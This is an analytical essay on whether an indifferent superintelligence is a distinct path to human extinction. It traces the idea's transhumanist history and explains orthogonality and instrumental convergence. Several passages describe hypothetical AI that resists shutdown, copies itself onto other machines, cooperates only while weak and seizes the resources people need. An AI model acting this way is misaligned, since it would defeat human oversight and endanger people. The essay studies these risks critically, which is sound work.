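# Is indifferent superintelligence a distinct path to human extinction?

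## What would make an extinction pathway distinct?

Human extinction is the death of every human being. For most of history, only natural events could plausibly have caused it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that, apart from a very large comet or asteroid impact, humanity probably faced no significant threat of extinction until the middle of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons then introduced one, and writers later added engineered disease and molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with tiny machines, some of which might copy themselves. Superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human, joined the list in the early 2000s. The worry was that such a machine could cause extinction without wanting anyone dead, simply because its goals took no account of human survival.

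Indifferent superintelligence may not be a distinct path to extinction. If a superintelligence killed people with an engineered virus, one might classify that as death by engineered disease, even though a machine caused it. Whether the machine's role makes it a separate danger depends on how one defines extinction, superintelligence and indifference, and on what a danger must have that the others lack to count as separate.

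### Extinction, catastrophe and existential risk

As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if some people survived. This would be true even if the only survivors were a few people who could no longer have children. Some forecasting studies use a slightly looser definition and count any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction.

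A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but may leave survivors, and there is no agreed threshold for how large that share must be. In the research review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people today. Forecasters often ask about the loss of more than 10% of the population within five years, which is the more useful threshold for comparing causes of extinction.

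A large nuclear war could kill most people without causing extinction. In the bleakest modelling that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, a war between the United States and Russia sends so much smoke into the upper atmosphere that harvests fail for years and over five billion people could die. Another team expects less soot and a milder outcome. Even in the bleakest case, about three billion people would be left, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

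Existential risk is a wider term than extinction risk. Bostrom defined it as a risk whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition includes futures in which people survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most people who ever live afterwards live badly. Sienicki and Sienicki go further, arguing that people might stay numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation goes. A takeover like that could be an existential catastrophe without mass death. It would also be hard to recognise because, as Greaves notes, an observer shortly afterwards could not be certain that it was permanent.

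Definitions of existential risk differ. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, in provisions that Congress passed in 2022, defines it only as the potential for human extinction, which excludes the permanent dictatorship. Under Bostrom's wording, a superintelligence built on Earth would arguably count as Earth-originating intelligent life, so such life would still exist even if the superintelligence had killed everyone. Greaves accepts that replacing humans with another kind of being, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors were intelligent and sentient. Whether such a replacement would be a catastrophe is a dispute about value, which need not be settled to ask whether everyone would die.

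### Superintelligence and indifference

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and science. Published definitions differ mostly in how large the margin must be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A press release from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, sets a lower threshold, which is the ability to outperform all humans at most such tasks (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The margin matters for extinction because an AI slightly better than any one person might still lose a contest against eight billion people.

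In the United States, "superintelligence" now also has a much looser official meaning. An executive order of September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition arguably includes spam filters.

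Indifference means giving human survival no weight of its own in one's goals. Suppose three planners each want to build a reservoir, and one possible site is a valley with a village in it. A malicious planner chooses the valley in order to flood the village. A planner who cares about the villagers accepts a worse site to spare them. An indifferent planner compares the sites on cost and volume of water, and floods the village only if the valley is the better site. The indifferent planner may even protect the villagers for as long as the project needs their labour.

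Indifference can be harmless, but it can also accompany deliberate killing. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes an AI agent that wipes out humanity to stop people from interfering with its objectives. The agent intends the deaths, but only as a means, and it bears nobody any ill will. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that evades human oversight and alters the Earth's environment on a large scale, and people die because nothing in its goals counted against their deaths. Both are cases of indifference in the sense defined above. Sienicki and Sienicki call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question because knowing the answer would tell us little about what a system is pursuing, what it can do, or whether anyone could stop it. Indifference might as easily lead to neglect as to killing, so the claim that it would lead to killing needs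 a separate argument.

### From first cause to last survivor

A pathway to extinction is a causal chain with three links: a first cause, a means of killing, and the death of the last survivors. This division follows Cotton-Barratt and colleagues fairly closely. They split an extinction process into origin, scaling and endgame, and match each phase to a line of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone.

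Their middle phase is about how harm grows. An asteroid's effects are global before anyone can react. A nuclear war scales by what they call leverage, since a few people at the top of a chain of command can set off enormous damage in one step. An epidemic cascades through many smaller steps, which leaves more chances to intervene. "Means of killing" is slightly broader than this phase because it also covers what people die of.

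*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle, Weitzdörfer and colleagues, 2018) divides the chain differently, sorting scenarios by the critical systems they damage, how the damage spreads, and how prevention and mitigation fail. This suits a catalogue of catastrophes, but it doesn't separate out the step from catastrophe to extinction, on which a claim about extinction most often depends. People live all over the planet. Some go months without outside contact, and some have several years of food stored. A process that wrecked every government and power grid would cause extinction only if it also reached submarine crews and isolated peoples, or made it impossible for them to survive. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise conclude that each step in a pathway needs its own argument, and that evidence of severe harm is not by itself evidence of extinction.

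The familiar names of risks do not distinguish pathways to extinction very well. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show this with two nuclear wars. In one, a faulty warning system leads a country to launch what it wrongly believes is a counterstrike, and everyone dies because the resulting nuclear winter makes it impossible to grow food. In the other, a conventional war is deliberately escalated into a nuclear one. The survivors never rebuild civilisation, and centuries later a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills their descendants. Both pathways involve nuclear weapons, but they start from different causes and end in different ways, and a safeguard against false alarms would not prevent the deliberate escalation.

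### Four tests

With the links separated, "is this a distinct pathway?" becomes four narrower questions about a risk and its rivals.

- Origin: does it begin from a cause that the other risks lack?
- Means: does it kill by a route that they lack?
- Completeness: once it has become a global catastrophe, is extinction likelier than it would be with the others?
- Response: do measures against the other risks fail against it?

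The origin test only works with broad kinds of cause, since every disaster has some cause unique to it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort origins by how many people trigger the harm and by what those people know and intend. A false alarm is an accident and a terrorist attack is malicious. They classed their AI agent as an "unseen" risk, where a small group sets off a harm it did not know was possible, because nobody then knew of a learning algorithm that could behave in such a way. That label no longer fits. By 2023, ÓhÉigeartaigh records, many leading technologists had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Under the same scheme, a harm that a small group foresees but does not intend is an accident, so the AI agent would now belong with the false alarm. If superintelligence has an origin of its own, it would have to lie in what starts the harm, a system acting on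 goals that nobody meant it to have, rather than in the makers' ignorance.

Means concerns how extinction happens, regardless of who or what causes it. A virus that an AI designs kills in the same way as one that a terrorist designs. A risk can therefore be distinct in origin but not in means, and a good deal of the disagreement over AI arises because some people have origin in mind while others have means in mind.

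Completeness has a simple formal version. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given risk causes extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe at all, g is the chance that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe, once it has happened, ends in extinction. The completeness test compares values of e and ignores the rest. One thing that could raise e is what they call agency: an actor that is trying to reach everybody can anticipate the survivors' plans and adapt to them, as a cloud of dust cannot. The formula does assume that the road to extinction runs through a global catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki keep a separate term for outcomes that arrive without one, such as a slow and permanent loss of human influence.

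The response test seldom gives a clear yes or no, because a measure may fail at one line of defence and work at another. Partial success still helps because the three factors in the formula multiply, so halving any one of them halves p. A shelter that keeps some people alive is therefore worth having even against a threat that nobody knows how to prevent.

None of this measures how probable a risk is. Suppose one hypothetical risk has a 10% chance of becoming a global catastrophe and, if it does, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, so its overall chance of causing extinction is 0.01%. Another has only a 0.01% chance of becoming a global catastrophe but would then have a 50% chance of killing everyone, so its overall chance is 0.005%. The second risk does better on the completeness test because it is 500 times more likely to kill everyone once it becomes a global catastrophe, but it is half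 as likely to cause extinction overall.

### The tests applied to an asteroid

An asteroid strike is a good test case because the physical facts are fairly well known and there are no motives to guess at. (An asteroid has no goals, so it is not even indifferent in the sense above.) The other pathways to compare it with are nuclear war, engineered disease and nanotechnology.

On origin the asteroid passes easily. All three rivals start with something people do, and an asteroid does not.

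An asteroid impact is mostly not distinct in how it would kill people. It throws up dust that blocks sunlight, and crops fail for years. Smoke from burning cities would do much the same after a nuclear war, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the two winters in the same endgame class, as damage to the habitat that people need. The impact differs in speed, since it has no early stage at which people could contain it.

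Whether an asteroid impact would kill everyone depends on the asteroid's size. Bostrom thought that an object would have to be more than 1 kilometre across, and probably 3 to 10, to cause human extinction. The asteroid that made the Chicxulub crater 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres wide, and its impact is the leading explanation for the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Researchers disagree about whether humanity would survive a similar impact. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one who rates the risk of extinction as high but allows that humanity might survive, and another who expects some populations to survive. Either way, the impact of a 10-kilometre asteroid looks harder to survive than a nuclear war, though an impact at the bottom of Bostrom's range may not be.

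The response test gives a mixed result for asteroids. Arms control and laboratory safety rules can't prevent an impact. Prevention requires telescopes and some way of deflecting whatever they find, such as the rocket carrying a nuclear bomb that Bostrom mentions. But a secure food supply that does not depend on normal sunlight would help after either an impact or a nuclear war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflection and food but not on the middle line of defence, which is meant to stop a catastrophe from becoming global, because a large impact is a global catastrophe almost as soon as it happens.

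ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance that an asteroid wider than a kilometre will hit the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. In 2002, Bostrom estimated that such an impact happens about once every half a million years, or 1 in 5,000 per century. The gap is roughly what one would expect now that astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids of that size and can rule out impacts from them.

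## How did superintelligence join the list of extinction risks in the 2000s?

Superintelligence joined the list of extinction risks through transhumanism, a movement with many members who wanted someone to build it, whereas astronomers and geologists put asteroids on the list.

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, such as ageing, disease and the capacity of the human brain. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, but the modern movement took shape in the late 1980s and the 1990s, partly on the mailing list of a Californian group, the Extropians. One subscriber was Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a letter about nanotechnology, Yudkowsky (1996) described the group as "transhuman technology advocates", and his later writing on AI did much to define the danger from superintelligence. Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist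 Association in 1998, used the word "posthumanity" for the society the movement hoped to reach, in which enhanced beings would have far greater mental and physical powers and much longer lives.

People with such hopes also drew up lists of ways the world could end, because their hopes and fears came from the same premises. Someone who expects tiny machines to repair ageing cells has to ask what else those machines could take apart. Transhumanists also thought that humanity had more to lose, since extinction would forfeit a future that could be enormously long and far better than the present. And nobody can learn to prevent extinction by trial and error, as Bostrom pointed out, so anyone who wanted to avoid it had to think about dangers that did not exist yet.

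### Nanotechnology came first

The engineer K. Eric Drexler centred *Engines of Creation* (1986) on the assembler, a machine for molecular nanotechnology that could also copy itself. He expected assemblers to bring cheap goods and cures for disease, but he also devoted a chapter to the dangers. Self-copying machines that fed on organic matter might outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust, an outcome that people in the field nicknamed "grey goo".

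Drexler also named thinking machines as a basic threat to life on Earth, though he did not treat them as wholly separate from nanotechnology. According to *Nanotech and AI*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, his book presented automated design as the way to make nanosystems too complex for human designers. People at the institute's meetings had argued since the first conference about which technology would arrive first. Outside that circle, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a bolder prediction about AI alone. He told a symposium co-sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards (Vinge, 1993).

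These ideas reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as the great dangers of the new century. He thought small groups might one day misuse these technologies with little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities. All three technologies could also involve things that copy themselves, so one mistake or attack could spread.

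Joy's worry about robots came partly from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected intelligent machines to outcompete people as superior species had outcompeted others. This would be a kind of indifference, since a competitor can starve its rivals without wanting them dead. But Moravec had in mind a fairly slow economic process that did not require one machine to seize control.

Unlike the transhumanists, Joy wanted humanity to relinquish the most dangerous lines of research. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, objected that Joy's "we" assumed a unity that humanity does not have. He argued that if some countries gave up AI, computers would still get cheaper, and the technology would come within reach of countries that had not agreed, then of smaller factions, and eventually of a lone programmer. He suggested that anyone who thought the world could relinquish computing should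 first get it to relinquish nuclear weapons as a test case.

### Bostrom's catalogue

Bostrom discussed his ideas with Joy and presented an early version of his paper on existential risks at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. The version published in 2002 put superintelligence into a ranked list with nuclear war, disease, asteroids and other risks, which neither Drexler nor Joy had done. Bostrom sorted the risks into four categories, whose names he adapted from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

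| Category | What happens | Where a faulty superintelligence appears |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | Fourth of eleven entries |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | In a footnote |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | Second of four entries |
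| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything that people value | No entry |

Of Bostrom's categories, bangs are the closest to extinction. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. The third was the possibility that people are living in a computer simulation that will be switched off. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, ahead of a genetically engineered disease and the accidental release of self-copying nanomachines. The rest of the list was unforeseen dangers, physics experiments that go wrong, natural disease, asteroids or comets, and runaway global warming.

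He meant this as a rough order of probability, but he gave no numbers and offered it more as a starting point for discussion than as a firm claim. The bar for inclusion was also low. Bostrom argued that nuclear war qualified as long as nobody could be sure it would not exterminate humanity. That is a reasonable test for whether a risk deserves study, but it does not show that nuclear war is likelier than engineered disease to kill everyone.

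The superintelligence entry is only four sentences long, including a pointer to Yudkowsky's work. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem. More computing power would help, so the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator. This kills the person who asked, because their body is usable matter, though the machine has no hostility toward them. Bostrom describes the mistake as turning a subgoal into a supergoal. A person wants the answer for the sake of something else and would give it up if getting it did too much harm, but the answer is the machine's only goal, so no amount of harm would make it stop.

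Bostrom's scenario depended on an enormous gap in intelligence between the machine and people. He assumed that such a gap would give the machine enough power to succeed, but he gave no argument in the entry for that assumption, or for why a machine would be likely to end up with such a goal. The scenario differed from the robot war of popular films, and in a footnote he rated as extremely small the chance that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate people in a conventional war.

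Bostrom also lists flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. He does not explain how this differs from the bang, but the definitions suggest an answer. A bang requires Earth-originating intelligent life to die out, and the machine might itself count as such life. If it also counts as a form of posthumanity, the outcome looks more like a shriek, even if every human is dead. The footnote to the crunches supports this reading, because Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely would be a shriek unless it was too limited to count as posthuman.

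Bostrom's distinction between bangs and shrieks therefore does not separate outcomes in which people survive from those in which they die out, as the question of human extinction requires. The solar-system calculator kills everyone but would arguably still qualify as a shriek, as would a machine that took over and left people alive in a poor sort of future.

The paper's best-known number has the same problem. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The number covers all four categories, including futures in which billions of people live, so it isn't a forecast of human extinction, let alone one about AI. It also has no end date. He called it a subjective opinion, and it rested partly on the risks he had listed and partly on indirect arguments. One of these was that people who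 doubt they are in a simulation should also doubt that humanity will reach posthumanity and run many simulations of its past.

### AI as the remedy

In the same paper, Bostrom recommended superintelligence as a technology "especially worth promoting". He thought humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that a superintelligence could help with other dangers. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up work on nanotechnology, shortening the dangerous period between when someone can build destructive nanomachines and when anyone can defend against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by making it easier to copy human minds into computers.

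Yudkowsky had made this point much more urgently a few years earlier. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical forum post, reproduces a 1999 message in which he gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of survival. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI that surpassed people, but he expected a nanotechnology war before 2015, possibly as early as 2003. On this timeline, AI would arrive too late unless someone sped up its development.

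*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person at first but able to improve its own design. The aim was to bring about the "Singularity", Yudkowsky's word for the creation of intelligence greater than human. He wanted it by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He named AI as the best candidate for bringing about the Singularity and nanotechnology as "the technology most likely to wipe out the human race". He did not expect nuclear war to cause extinction, and thought it would probably set civilisation back by ten to fifty years.

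Yudkowsky set the deadline by comparing when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its existing rate and nobody intervened. He estimated about 2010 for nanotechnology and 2020 for AI, so AI had to close a gap of about ten years. In case it didn't, he proposed building shelters in space to preserve some part of humanity, and having an AI design ready to run on the very powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. In a message to the Extropians' list in July 2000, he warned that things would look much worse if nanotechnology arrived within five years and nobody had the code for such an AI ready.

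*The Plan to Singularity* also proposed a non-profit to carry out the work. This became the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which started in July 2000 and later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. After the institute was created, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. But the changes he listed concerned how to develop the AI, and the warning about nanotechnology stayed in the text.

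In 1999 and 2000, fear of nanotechnology was a main reason to hurry, and Yudkowsky said so explicitly. The danger from AI itself slowed him down surprisingly little, in hindsight. He wrote in the plan that he didn't think "we can afford to be picky" about what kind of Singularity humanity would get. On its website, as quoted in the satirical post, the institute was confident that an AI built to its proposed design would be friendly, and guessed that the AI would surpass people in around 2008 or 2010.

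By June 2001 Yudkowsky's emphasis had changed. *Creating Friendly AI*, his nearly book-length treatment of how to give an AI goals that would make it benefit people and not harm them, described unfriendly AI as an existential risk. It cited a draft of Bostrom's list, where badly programmed superintelligence was already fourth. Bostrom in turn cited an earlier draft of *Creating Friendly AI* for his solar-system example. Drexler's endorsement appeared on the opening page of *Creating Friendly AI*.

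Bostrom used the solar-system story to show how things could go wrong, but Yudkowsky used it to argue that the problem might be soluble. In his version, a sceptic imagines an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Yudkowsky pointed out that the story alarms people only because everyone, including the sceptic, can tell that this behaviour is unfriendly. If people have whatever it takes to make that judgement, he argued, then perhaps programmers could build an AI that had it too.

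Nanotechnology was still a reason to build AI early, but it was no longer the only one. Yudkowsky believed that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, though he thought this was beside the point. He argued that friendly AI was "the best challenge to confront first" because a safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. He also argued that faster computers would make it easier to build an AI but not obviously easier to build a friendly one, so if careful researchers waited, less careful people would become able to build an AI.

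Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, stated the argument for speed most clearly. He argued that humanity would probably have to take the risk of building superintelligence at some point. If it developed nanotechnology first, it would face the danger of nanotechnology and then, if it survived, the danger of superintelligence. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could remove the danger of nanotechnology. He concluded that humanity should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

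Bostrom gave no figures, but an invented example shows what his argument depends on. Suppose that each technology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity when it arrives. If nanotechnology arrives first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If superintelligence arrives first and then makes nanotechnology safe, the chance is 80%. But if haste raised the risk from superintelligence itself above 36%, this advantage would disappear. Developing superintelligence "with great care" can therefore conflict with developing it "as soon as possible", and most of the later disagreement about timing is about which should take priority.

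The same paper introduced the example that replaced the solar-system calculator in most later discussions. Bostrom first mentions a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible to illustrate that a very intelligent machine need not have humanlike motives. He later describes how a well-meaning team could accidentally create such a machine by getting its goal system wrong, which could then turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example makes the indifference easier to see because, while someone might imagine that solving a great mathematical problem was worth a sacrifice, nobody thinks that about making paperclips.

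In these early texts, superintelligence already overlaps with the older dangers. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop technologies including mature molecular manufacturing, which headed his list of bangs. Yudkowsky thought that a machine able to predict how proteins fold could soon acquire nanotechnology by ordering custom DNA and proteins from commercial laboratories, though he added that a superhuman intelligence would probably have enormous power even without such tools. Superintelligence was fairly distinct on the origin test from the start, since the disaster began with a machine's goals and not with a war, an attack or an escaped replicator. It was less distinct on the means test because the scenarios relied heavily on nanotechnology.

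### The 2008 volume

In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Its contributors included the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, who wrote on accidents in physics experiments, and specialists on volcanoes, climate and nuclear policy. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI, in which he argued that a machine might kill people without hating them. On his website, he says the chapter deals with AI "as both a potential catastrophe and a potential solution". On the same page he calls everything he had dated 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, which includes *The Plan to Singularity* and *Creating Friendly AI*.

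The book covered global catastrophes, not only extinction, so AI appeared alongside several dangers that few people expected to kill everyone.

Bostrom and Ćirković put the chapters on nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology and nanotechnology in a part on hostile acts. They put AI in a part on unintended consequences, along with climate change, pandemics and physics accidents. This grouping by origin separates AI from the three technologies that people most often compare it with. The division is rough, because a nuclear war can start by accident and somebody could use an AI as a weapon, but it fits the paperclip example, in which nobody intends harm.

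The volume gave the subject academic respectability, but AI was still an unusual entry. States had already built nuclear and biological weapons, and the chapters on them could draw on decades of research, whereas the AI chapter was about a machine that did not exist. The chapter's author worked at an institute whose purpose was to build a friendly version of that machine. In the same year, Bostrom's institute at Oxford held a conference on global catastrophic risks and asked participants to estimate the chance of each danger, including AI.

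### Does the origin of the idea count against it?

Some critics think this history discredits the category. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked in the movement and later wrote a history of ideas about human extinction, argues that the concept of existential risk contains a transhumanist vision of the future. Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of existing AI systems, make a broader argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they consider overlapping ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

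Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive both the race to build AI with general human-level ability and the fear that it will destroy humanity. On their account, the fear helps present a particular group as the people who should build the technology, and it draws money and attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and worker exploitation. They prefer AI systems with narrow, well-defined purposes, which engineers can test for safety.

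This criticism has some basis in Bostrom's paper. His definition of a "crunch" puts a permanent failure to become posthuman in the same general class of disaster as extinction, even if people live contentedly for millions of years. He lists "technological arrest" and "dysgenic" pressures as possible causes. The second is the idea that more intelligent people might have fewer children and so make the species less intelligent over time, though he doubts that this could matter, because measured IQ had been rising and genetic change is slow. Someone who rejects the goal of posthumanity has little reason to accept these entries on his list.

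The history of the Singularity Institute also supports part of the complaint. When it sought support in its early years, the institute argued that there was a terrible danger, that a friendly AI was therefore needed, and that people who understood how to build one needed funding. That conclusion would have suited someone who already wanted superintelligence.

This history does not settle whether a superintelligence could kill everyone, and the claim that it could does not depend on transhumanist values the way the crunches do. Someone who thinks posthumanity undesirable, or even absurd, can still object to a machine that kills all human beings. Transhumanists did not invent the underlying worry either. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 lecture that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener anticipated much of the paperclip example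 when he warned that anyone who uses a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

Transhumanists had reason to exaggerate the danger, because it made their work sound important, but also to play it down, because they wanted the technology. The second motive seems to have been stronger in *The Plan to Singularity*, where Yudkowsky wrote at length about how to avoid public opposition to AI and much less about what would happen if the AI had the wrong goals.

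The idea's origin does matter when deciding how much to trust judgements that nobody else can check. A reader can evaluate the argument that a machine with a single goal might use up what people need to live, regardless of who thought of it. But Bostrom's ranking and his 25% summarise one person's sense of the evidence, so it is fair to ask how reliable such judgements were in his circle. The predictions his circle attached dates to do not inspire much confidence. No nanotechnological war broke out between 2003 and 2015, and the Singularity Institute did not produce a transhuman AI in 2008 or 2010.

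## Why would an AI that is indifferent to people kill them?

Bostrom's solar-system calculator and his paperclip maximiser kill people without any hostility toward them. These stories show how such a thing could happen, but not why anyone should expect it. The supporting argument took shape between 2008 and 2012, in work by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. It has four premises:

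1. A highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including one that gives people no weight.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference.
3. People use resources that the machine could use, and they can interfere with it.
4. The machine is capable enough to act on these reasons and succeed.

If all four are true, a machine could have good reason to kill people, or let them die, to achieve a goal that has nothing to do with them.

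Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". He was describing a machine advanced enough to rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Most ways of doing that would kill everyone, so people would survive only if the machine considered its effects on them when choosing between plans.

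### Intelligence and goals

The first premise is known as the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent seeks for its own sake. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person and have no final goal except to calculate digits of pi or count grains of sand.

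Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. Someone who is good at planning can plan a famine relief effort or a bank robbery, and being good at planning doesn't in itself incline them towards either.

Bostrom argued that people are a poor guide to minds in general because all human brains are nearly identical. The thesis can seem wrong if we generalize from the intelligent people we know, who share many values. He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky's chapter, in which the covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and presumably never asked whether a giant insect would. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be kind or wise may be making a similar mistake.

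One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is morally right and then do it. Bostrom argued that, even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be an excellent planner and still lack whatever ability it takes to understand them. He compared such a machine to a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

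Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which premise he denied. Caplan (2016) accepted the part that matters most here, that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of Yudkowsky's wording too full of jargon to judge.

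The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom separately claimed that a machine with a simple goal, like calculating pi, would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. He wrote that before anyone had trained an AI on a large share of everything people have written, and the claim is much less secure than the thesis.

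### Resources and interference

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to resist. It could play more chess with more computers, so it also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Nobody gave the robot a goal of surviving or spreading. Omohundro thought that without careful design it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

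Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps achieve another goal, and it is convergent if it helps with a wide range of goals. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would try to keep its goal because it would expect fewer paperclips if it let someone change it.

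Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to file a tax return, he pointed out, but they file one because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want. His version also has more qualifications. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. It might not gather resources if its technology is poor, or if rivals have already taken everything within reach.

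Bostrom thought, however, that with advanced technology even a modest goal could lead to unlimited acquisition. Suppose a machine has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance it miscounted or one is defective, so it can improve its expected result by checking again, and then again with better instruments. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the machine can get more resources without giving anything up and has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

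The third premise concerns people. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) pointed out that human survival requires scarce resources. They imagined superintelligent AIs that harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If using that energy for something else served the AIs' goals better than keeping people alive, people would probably not survive.

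Taken literally, Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms gives a weaker reason for an indifferent AI to kill people than its need for energy and space does. All the human bodies on Earth weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the planet's mass, so they would add almost nothing to a machine's supply of matter. But people also need sunlight, farmland, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures. A machine could kill everyone by taking or altering these, without using the atoms in human bodies.

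People can also interfere, by switching the machine off, changing its goals or building a rival. This gives it another reason to kill them, one that depends more on timing. The danger from this motive is greatest when the machine could defeat people but they could still stop it if it waited. Before then, while it is weak and depends on people, it would gain nothing by attacking and would probably lose. Once it is so powerful that nobody could threaten it, it has no need to attack in self-defence. Bostrom warned that good behaviour while a machine is weak would prove little. A machine that cooperates only because doing so serves its goal will stop once something else serves that goal better.

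The fourth premise, that the machine would be capable enough to kill people, depends on what physical means it could use and what defences people would have. If only the other three premises hold, the machine would have a reason to kill people but no way to do it.

### A world with 100 units

Suppose the world contains 100 units of resources, and people need 10 of them to survive. An AI gets one point for every unit it uses, and nothing in its score refers to people. It would score 90 if it left people their 10 units and 100 if it used everything. It uses everything because that scores higher, and people die.

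The AI may know that people will die, and may be able to predict how they will feel about it. This knowledge does not change its choice because the deaths do not affect the score. The AI would have taken the 10 units for the same reason if they had been supporting a forest or an empty car park.

The result does depend on details of the situation, and fairly small changes can reverse it.

| Situation | Score if people keep 10 units | Score if the AI takes everything | Better plan for the AI |
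|---|---|---|---|
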